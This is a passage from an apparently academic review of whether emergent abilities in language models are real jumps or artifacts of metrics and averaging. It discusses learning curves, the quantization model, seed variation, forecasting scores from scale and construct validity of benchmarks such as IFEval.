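In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that a threshold remained in some cases even under continuous metrics, which suggests that strict or discontinuous scoring does not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss rather than size, using checkpoints from throughout the training of the three main models.

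Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On all four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. That value applies only to the training text and tokenizer used here.

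Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, also stayed at chance until the threshold. The second was the Brier score, where lower is better. They point out that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, so switching from the first habit to the second halves the score. Real improvement starts only below 0.75, and on both exams the models got below it only after passing the threshold.

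Du and colleagues think this also explains LaMDA's smooth curves. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues infer from the size of the published values, only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for guessing on the four tasks shown. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models, but a model can assign more probability to every option, right and wrong alike, without getting better at telling them apart.

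This is a good reply to the broad version of the metric argument, whose first step overlooks that average loss over all text can fall smoothly while ability on a particular task stays flat. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the delay either, because scores on a reading-comprehension test with much the same format improved from the start. But the curves climb gradually after the threshold, so the finding is a delayed start to improvement rather than a sudden leap. The continuous metrics cover only the two exams. The mathematical problems were still scored by exact match, so the difficulty of getting every part of a long answer right could account for their flat stretch. A threshold in exam scores could also come just as easily from gaining enough knowledge to answer hard questions as from a new internal organisation.

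Evidence from smaller systems also counts against attributing every jump to the choice of metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes addition models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results fell into separate clusters even when the researchers measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, so no scoring rule can reveal a solution in a model with fewer. Both results are compatible with the claims of Schaeffer and colleagues, who left room for real emergence, but they rule out the stronger claim that all emergence is an artifact of the metric.

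### Whole tasks and worked examples

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics of the metric argument but thinks jumps can still matter. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially those that require a chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the rest. Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a task into steps before they have solved it, so they may be unable to find a smooth measure that would have predicted the jump, even if one exists.

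He is right about usefulness. Someone who needs a contract with eight mandatory clauses gets little from a model that usually includes six, so a strict score describes that user's experience better than a partial-credit one. This is a reason to report strict scores, but not a reason to think that a model that meets the strict standard has changed its method.

Another doubt about the 2022 tests is that many put worked examples in the prompt, and models can learn a task from such examples without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that it confounds claims about emergence. Drawing on more than 1,000 experiments, they attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, the model's memory and its knowledge of language.

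If in-context learning explains the jumps, then jumps on a dozen tasks may all reflect improvement in that one skill rather than a dozen new abilities. When a test of instruction following uses prompts that contain both a task description and two solved examples, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model relied on. IFEval avoids this problem because its prompts contain only the request. But in-context learning also has to develop somehow, and it could do so through a change in the model's internal organisation.

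### What partial credit can hide

A smoother metric is not always better, because partial credit can hide a real change. Vasileva records a partial score beside each pass or fail. Her prompts each ask for a specific number of words, from 40 to 60. A 48-word reply to a prompt that asks for 50 fails but earns a partial score of about 0.96. If credit falls in proportion to the error, as this example implies, a model that ignores the number and always writes 50 words would average about 89% partial credit over that range while passing only one target in 21, or 5%. If a later version read the number and counted correctly, its partial score would rise by 11 points and its strict score by 95.

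In this example, the steep curve from strict scoring is the better guide, since only one of the two models used the number. The example also calls for caution about Vasileva's suggestion that high partial credit demonstrates comprehension of a constraint, because a model can earn most of the credit with a habit that happens to suit the range of the test.

Rescaling can also make any score that rises with scale, however steeply, rise in a straight line. For example, taking the logarithm of exact match and dividing by the length of the answer recovers the smooth loss curve with its sign reversed. This is a good reason to distrust arguments from the shape of a curve, whether they are for or against a qualitative shift.

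Schaeffer and colleagues removed one reason for inferring a qualitative change. Before their paper, a jump seemed to require some special cause in the model. Ordinary improvement can produce the same jump under a strict metric, so a jump is weak evidence that the model represents instructions differently. A threshold like the one on MMLU, which still appears under a continuous metric with a sensible baseline, is better evidence that something specific happened, though it doesn't identify what.

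A smooth curve is not evidence that the model stayed the same. The metric argument starts from the smooth decline in loss but doesn't explain it. The model may be learning more cases, using what it knows more reliably, or slowly building a new encoding. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition built a new encoding gradually, so tracking only the growth of its rotation method would have shown a smooth curve throughout.

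## How a smooth average can contain abrupt changes

A benchmark score can rise steadily even if every improvement behind it is sudden. Suppose a model learns 100 constraint types one at a time, at even intervals, and goes straight from always failing to always succeeding on each. Its average score climbs in a nearly straight line. Psychologists had this problem with the learning curves of people and animals long before language models existed, and they found a way to detect the sudden changes that averaging obscures.

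### Group learning curves

In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned against inferring how individuals learn from a group's average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) recounts his argument that infinitely many sets of individual learning curves can produce the same average. Suppose four people must sort pictures into two categories. Each person guesses, and is right half the time, until they discover the rule, and then makes no more mistakes.

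| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learner 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learner 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Learner 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 62.5 | 75 | 87.5 | 100 |

The average improves by the same amount in every block and passes through 75%, a score that none of the four ever gets.

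Smith and Ell credit the remedy, the backward learning curve, to another psychologist, Hayes. It works as follows:

1. Divide the trials into short blocks and choose a criterion for success. Smith and Ell use blocks of six trials and a criterion of 0.83, or five correct answers out of six.
2. For each learner, find the block that starts a long run at or above the criterion, and call it block 0.
3. Renumber the learner's other blocks from there, so that the block just before is −1 and the block just after is 1.
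4. Average the learners' scores at each new block number.

For the four imaginary learners, the realigned average is 50% at block −1 and 100% at block 0. In an experiment where people sorted striped patterns by a simple rule, the backward curve rose 40 points between two consecutive blocks. Participants averaged 56% before the criterion and 97% after it.

Part of such a jump could come from the alignment itself. Block −1 can't contain five correct answers, because the run would then have started earlier, and the blocks after 0 can't fall below five. Luck therefore lowers the scores before block 0 and raises them after it. To measure this effect, Smith and Ell simulated 676 learners whose true accuracy they had set in advance. Simulated learners whose scores matched those of people had true accuracies very close to their scores, so the human jump was real. The same check would be useful when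 researchers align several training runs of a language model at the point where each first succeeds.

Even one learner's curve can combine a fast process with a slow one. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on trials with no water available than on trials with water. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the animals learned the rule quickly but only gradually came to act on it when water was available. A language model could similarly learn to encode an instruction quickly, then improve slowly as it gets better at using that encoding.

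Smith and Ell also found that existing models of human categorisation, which learn through many small corrections, could not reproduce people's sudden improvements. Language models also learn through small corrections, but a network trained this way can still improve abruptly, as Nanda and colleagues' grokking network did.

### The quantization model

A benchmark score usually averages one model's results over many prompts, rather than averaging over many learners, but the arithmetic is the same. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain how a language model's average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. The paper assumes that prediction draws on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. It also assumes that models learn the most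 useful quanta first, and that how often predictions need each quantum follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and a great many are needed rarely.

Let p_k be the share of predictions that need skill k, and suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill. The loss on a prediction is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

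$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

because the shares add up to 1. The last sum is the share of predictions that need a skill the model hasn't learned yet. It is easy to work out if p_k = 1/(k(k+1)), so that half of all predictions need skill 1, a sixth need skill 2 and a twelfth need skill 3. Each share can then be written as a difference, and neighbouring terms cancel:

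$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With a = 0 and b = 1, the average loss after the model has learned n skills is 1/(n+1). It is 0.5 after one skill, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. Learning the hundredth skill reduces the loss from 1 to 0 on every prediction that needs it, but lowers the average by only about 0.0001. On a graph of the average, the first few skills are visible as steps and the later ones blend into a smooth curve.

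Michaud and colleagues derive the general case. If p_k is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss the model can still remove is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The example above is close to α = 1. For Pythia, a family of open language models, they measured an exponent of 0.083 as the number of parameters grew. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, as they assume, halving the removable loss would require about 4,200 times as many skills.

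"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether many abrupt gains can average into a smooth curve, using artificial data with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that abrupt gains can produce a smooth average when the data fit the paper's assumptions.

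The evidence from ordinary text is less clear. When Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on single tokens against Pythia model size, some curves dropped sharply at one size, but most fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. This explanation is hard to refute because it can fit both sharp and gradual curves by varying the number of quanta involved. They acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

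They also looked for the quanta directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, and many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strong test of it.

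### Abrupt changes within a single example

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on one token is an average of sorts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divided it further. Training moves a model through a space that has one dimension for each parameter. Any movement in this space is the sum of movements along separate directions, each of which contributes to the change in loss. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution between one checkpoint and the next is approximately

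$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where θ_t stands for the model's parameters at checkpoint t. The first factor is how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the model moved that way. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, adds up the contributions over training, and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

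In the main test, a small transformer with nine million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column, as in 47 + 38. When the researchers grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected each digit's position but did not isolate those that required a carry. In the best group, 51% of the digits required one, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. POLCA forms groups separately along each direction, which gave it more chances to produce a pure group, but a group along the second direction alone was 90% carries.

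The researchers then counted the groups whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. These made up 35.5% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results. Its groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

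A breakthrough in one of these component curves does not necessarily mean that the model's behavior changed abruptly. The total loss on the same examples fell much more smoothly, so someone testing the model's sums might have seen only gradual improvement. The result also depends on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider how to choose them an open question. Even so, it is evidence that gradual improvement on a single prompt can include abrupt changes in its components.

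### Different results from different random seeds

Developers usually train one model at each size, but the outcome depends partly on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used hundreds of training runs with different seeds for its addition models, and their results fell into separate clusters.

These models trained on sums of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. A plot of one run per size may therefore show a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. There was also a real threshold size below which no run succeeded. Successful runs appeared suddenly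 above it, well before most runs succeeded.

Variation between seeds can also make larger models look worse. In another task, models had to count from one number to another over a longer range than they had seen in training. As the models got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose, in a U-shaped curve. Among runs with more than 50% accuracy, however, performance kept improving with width. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The invented figures below show how this can happen, assuming that failed runs score zero.

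| Model width | Runs that succeed | Average accuracy of those runs | Average accuracy of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Medium | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Wide | 90% | 95% | 86% |

A medium-width model is less likely than a narrow one to learn to count, but when it does learn, it counts better. A developer with only one medium model could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that extra width damages the ability to count. The experiment doesn't explain why medium models learn the task less often.

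Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more.

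Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a model was not producing valid answers. The two groups differed in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format, not in how much history or law they knew. The split remained under a continuous metric, but the 80 runs' losses on the general training text were distributed around a single smooth peak. Models with very similar overall loss could therefore differ in whether they answered in the required form.

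These models had lost only their top layers, and the layers below were already fully pretrained. Some of the failing runs may have had most of what they needed and lacked only a working connection to the output. If so, success in the other runs would reflect better use of what the model had already learned. The experiment did not include the probes or interventions needed to test this.

### Inserting later attention patterns

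In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked abrupt gains during the training of small but real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The tasks were simple predictions, such as finishing a repeated string, continuing a numbered list or choosing the right name in a sentence about two people.

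On the repeated string, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned the task. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run.

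To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. They recorded the pattern of every head in the first checkpoint that succeeded. Then they gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before it, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later version until they had tested every head. They selected the 16 heads whose replacement raised the probability of the correct token most. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the later checkpoint's success.

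The earlier checkpoint could nearly do the task once it was given the later model's attention patterns, so the rest of the model already worked well enough. This is a stronger result than finding that the new patterns and the new ability appeared at the same time. But the intervention brings success forward by only one checkpoint, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they were testing. The inserted patterns also contained the later model's solution to which tokens to attend to, so it would be wrong to conclude that the earlier model already had the whole ability without using it.

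Artificial tasks helped to explain why such patterns appear abruptly. When Baherwani and colleagues knew the correct pattern, they could nudge the attention heads towards it, and the long plateau before learning disappeared. Without the nudge, longer sequences produced longer plateaus. Models were slow to find the few relevant tokens among many, but progressed quickly afterwards.

Different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. In the 410-million-parameter model, two such prompts shared about six of their 16 most important heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, so they apparently relied on partly the same machinery. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model may first learn to carry out a procedure, then learn at various later points to recognise the prompts that call for it.

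### What scale adds

Larger models learn more of these skills and learn them sooner. Two studies from 2026 examine which skills a model gains first and why extra parameters help.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks needed one operation, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running". Others combined operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form, translation and finally multi-step tasks.

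An order like this doesn't require abrupt learning, since gradual curves also cross a threshold at different times. It may largely reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The order was substantially less consistent across models when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. Combined tasks passed the threshold after their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22, the combined task passed it before at least one of its parts, which could not happen if skills were learned in a strict sequence from parts to combinations.

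They predicted the learning curve of each combined task from the curves of tasks with similar internal activations. The predictions were good when the comparison set included other combined tasks, but clearly worse when it included only single-operation tasks. Combined tasks therefore had something in common beyond their parts. The common factor might be a broad ability to chain operations, which would matter for prompts with several constraints, or it might be the stricter requirement of an exact match after two or more steps.

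*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that size helps because small models, though often able to represent a rare task, fail to retain it during training. The paper's mathematical model has room for a fixed number of features and keeps those with the greatest utility, defined as a task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task.

Suppose that 95% of the data come from a common task and 5% from a rare one, and that the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities of the common task's first five features are then 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features uses them all for the common task, however much data it sees, while a model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. This fifth feature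 reduces the total loss only slightly, but it reduces the loss on the rare task by more than half.

During training, this competition appears as repeated learning and forgetting. A small model learns a little from a batch of rare examples, but later batches of common examples overwrite what it learned. A larger model retains the gain until the next batch of rare examples and builds on it. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding invented tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens and compare any two of them. Larger models could learn tasks that appeared less often in the data, and they did well on both the pairs they had seen and pairs held back from training.

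In an instruction-following model, the common task might be writing bullet points and the rare one avoiding the letter "e". A larger model could learn the rare task without changing how it handles the common one. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than making the model larger. If extra examples of rare instructions can replace extra parameters, then at least part of the benefit of scale is that the model can follow more kinds of instructions.

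### Why hidden jumps are compatible with wider coverage

A smooth average can also contain abrupt changes when a model merely learns to answer more prompts. If a model filled in a table of stored answers to IFEval's 541 prompts one entry at a time, its score would rise in steps of less than 0.2 points. Researchers could detect each step, for instance by fitting a curve with a possible break to each prompt's results, but the table would still contain no general understanding of instructions.

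In the quantization model, scale adds skills and leaves earlier ones unchanged, which is close to a mathematical description of wider coverage. The model doesn't include the change that matters most here, in which one general encoding replaces many narrow skills. Michaud and colleagues recognise that scaling might change what networks learn altogether, and leave the question to future studies of what happens inside the networks.

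A model can learn a general rule that still covers only one narrow task. Carrying applies to a great many sums, and Huang and colleagues' larger models correctly compared tokens in pairs they had never seen. If a model's representation of instructions changed and the change took effect directly, the model should improve on many kinds of instruction at about the same time. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found were scattered even among prompts for one task, which counts against such a change in those models. It doesn't rule one out, because a shared encoding could form first and the model could start using it for individual prompts later, much as the mice acted on their knowledge only after a delay.

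Another experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that a hidden split can still reflect a difference in general rules. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model gets the right answer whether it moves the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

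All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. With six layers and a suitable mixture of other sentences, most of the 80 runs followed the correct rule on every test sentence, and some followed the wrong one on every sentence. Models that followed either rule scored about 100% on familiar sentences, so the researchers could tell them apart only by testing sentences on which the rules disagree. The two peaks in the results suggested that the models had learned different things, and the test sentences showed which rule each had learned.

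None of these studies used an instruction-following benchmark, and most did not involve instructions. Michaud, Kangaslahti, Baherwani and their colleagues studied text prediction or how models learn artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues used invented tasks consisting of three tokens, with no request in words. Liu and colleagues included operations that people often ask for, such as capitalizing text, but conveyed them mainly through worked examples. The Qwen experiment came closest, because some runs gave valid multiple-choice answers and others did not. A valid answer had to follow a required format, but the format was the same for every question and the models had trained on it.

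## What an aggregate score can and cannot predict

People use aggregate scores to make two kinds of prediction. Forward extrapolation uses the scores of existing models to predict a later model's score on the same benchmark. Outward extrapolation uses a model's results on the benchmark's prompts to predict its results on instructions that the benchmark didn't sample. For example, a developer whose models have scored 60, 68 and 76 extrapolates forward by expecting the next model to score 84, and outward by telling customers that the new model is better at following instructions.

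Benchmark scores can correctly predict how later models will score on the same benchmark without predicting how those models will handle unfamiliar prompts. In the earlier example with 400 familiar and 100 unfamiliar prompts, a model scores 84% if it passes every familiar prompt and only 20 unfamiliar ones. A long record of accurate forecasts shows that the trend is steady, but it could be just as steady if each new model had only trained on more requests like those in the benchmark. Conversely, nobody could have used the early accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network on unseen pairs to forecast its later rise, yet the network learned a method that worked on almost all of those pairs.

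### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Forward extrapolation works best for pretraining loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a common formula for it:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and ε is the loss that would remain no matter how large p and d became. Researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. If ι were 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters would shrink the second term by about 19%.

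Even this trend can be hard to find. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The results depended heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They saw no trend when they used the best of only four combinations of settings at each scale, but they got an accurate one when they used the best of 256.

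Scores on particular tasks are less regular. Lourie and colleagues cite a study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Like Du and colleagues, they treat models with the same loss on the same training data as having the same abilities. This assumption is of limited use for forecasting, because no one has observed which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached. It also has exceptions. The Qwen runs with different seeds had similar losses on general text, but only some of them learned to give valid multiple-choice answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites another case, in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities after a shift in the data.

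A year after the paper that called emergent abilities a possible mirage, some of the same researchers looked for the point at which predictability disappears. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a model's probabilities become a score on each question. The evaluator starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer among everything it could write next, then divides it by the total probability of the listed options to get the right answer's share. The model gets the question right if no wrong option has a larger share.

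The invented figures below show how a model can improve at the first step and do worse at the last.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Probability of wrong answer 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Probability of wrong answer 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability of wrong answer 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total for the four options | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Right answer's share of that total | 0.40 | 0.40 |
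| Result | Right | Wrong |

The later model assigns the right answer five times the probability that the earlier model did, but it assigns one wrong answer a still higher probability. To forecast the result, we would also need to predict the probability of that wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the value at each step in calculating a score tracked training computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy lowered the figure further. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but it did not restore the correlation here,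 because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

The fall from 90% to 40% is the most convincing part of this evidence. The further fall for accuracy is partly built into the measure, because the score on a single question is always 0 or 1. Even if a question goes from wrong to right once and stays right in every larger model, its rank correlation with computation exceeds 0.75 only if the change comes in roughly the middle half of the models. Correlation among existing models is also only indirect evidence about forecasts for new ones.

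Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong answers changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right one. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with scale, so it might be possible to forecast the probability of each wrong answer separately. However, for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

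IFEval has no listed options, but the probabilities of alternative tokens can still affect the score. A model that always writes its most probable next token will continue in capitals only if the capitalised token is more probable than every alternative. The most probable alternative is often the same word in lower case. Training that makes this alternative slightly less probable could raise the score a lot, and a forecast based only on the capitalised token's probability would miss that gain.

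Broader averages are easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks, even though individual tasks remained hard to predict. But a forecast of a broad average is little help in predicting the individual results behind it. Berti and colleagues recount an early example in which overall loss fell smoothly with model size, while accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Even allowing for the wide gap between the last two sizes, someone with only the loss curve could not have known that addition would improve so much.

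### What thousands of leaderboard models can show

The evidence for sudden abilities came mostly from a few well-known model families. Sun and Wang (2025) instead analysed thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Berti and colleagues report that the study covered 1,186 models on six older benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, including IFEval. Sun and Wang fitted curves relating score to model size, allowing for differences between architectures.

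The curves for all twelve benchmarks were continuous, with no sharp transitions, though some rose and fell in waves. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the older benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. On IFEval, scores declined at the largest sizes.

This is good evidence about public models as a group. Someone who knows only the size of a model on the leaderboard has no reason to expect a sudden improvement at any particular size. It is much weaker evidence about what happens as one developer scales up one design. If several families each jump at a different size, their combined curve will rise gradually, just as the average of four sudden learners did. The statistical method also fits smooth curves, so it would tend to round off a jump even if many models jumped at the same size.

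The decline on IFEval also doesn't show that extra parameters make models worse at following instructions. The largest models on a leaderboard can differ from the smaller ones in age, training data and amount of post-training, and adjusting for architecture doesn't remove those differences.

Another of Sun and Wang's results illustrates the same problem. They found a clear difference between models with and without post-training, but no significant difference between models whose developers had used fine-tuning, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Yet Pyatkin and colleagues raised a Tülu 3 checkpoint's score by eleven points using reinforcement learning that rewarded the kinds of constraint in IFEval. Most developers of leaderboard models may not have rewarded those constraints, and a comparison of broad training categories averages over such differences.

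### Construct validity

Outward extrapolation requires a different kind of evidence, which psychologists have long called evidence of construct validity. They can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they design tests for these traits and then have to show that the tests measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability or trait of interest, called the construct.

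Convergent evidence is agreement between tests meant to measure the same thing. If IFEval measures instruction following in general, models that do well on it should also do well on a test with different constraints and base requests. Discriminant evidence is weak or no agreement between tests of different things. If IFEval scores matched scores on a history exam just as closely, we would suspect that both tests were measuring something broader.

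Model size makes it hard to show that two benchmarks measure different skills. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks are likely to correlate across models of different sizes, even if the skills are otherwise unrelated. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this problem with results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. He first applied a standard factor model, a social science method that explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. One ability dominated, and it appeared to stand in for model size. He therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than the standard factor model and predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws.

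A correlation between two instruction-following benchmarks is more informative among models of similar size. Even then, the scores can correlate because developers trained for both benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers assess the papers for 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some of these judgments are subjective. When two reviewers assessed the same papers, they agreed only moderately, so the figure for contested definitions in particular is approximate.

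The review also shows that a good sample of one kind of problem can be a poor guide to another. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score may predict its score on another AIME paper but reveal little about how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, IFEval's constraints must be checkable, so they can include a minimum word count but not a request to be tactful.

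Instruction following also affects scores on tests of other abilities. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured output such as JSON, which can be difficult for a model. A model that reasons correctly but breaks the format may fail a reasoning test. If later training fixes only its formatting, its reasoning score and its IFEval score will rise together, and the correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence of one general ability. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately.

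Before collecting any correlations, researchers need a view of what they should find. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three philosophical accounts of what makes a test valid:

- On the causal account, the ability must exist and must cause the test results.
- On the inferential account, there must be adequate support for the conclusions that people draw from the scores.
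- On the nomological account, a theory specifies how the ability should relate to other abilities and to simple tasks, and the results must fit those predictions.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account for language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and that research on models' internals has so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. The inferential account avoids this difficulty but gives researchers little help in defining the ability. The nomological account helps them define it through a network of expected relations, which is easier to test on models than on people because researchers can give one model as many tests as they like. He suggests starting from theories of human abilities, while accepting that the relations may differ in language models.

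An aggregate score is a sensible way to establish whether a model follows instructions well across many situations, but it would not settle whether the model's representation of instructions had changed. That is a claim about an internal cause of the model's answers, so it needs causal evidence.

### The keystone argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam works as a test of a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A teacher who knows the common mistakes can choose a few questions that expose them all.

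The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. More formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a smallest set of examples for which

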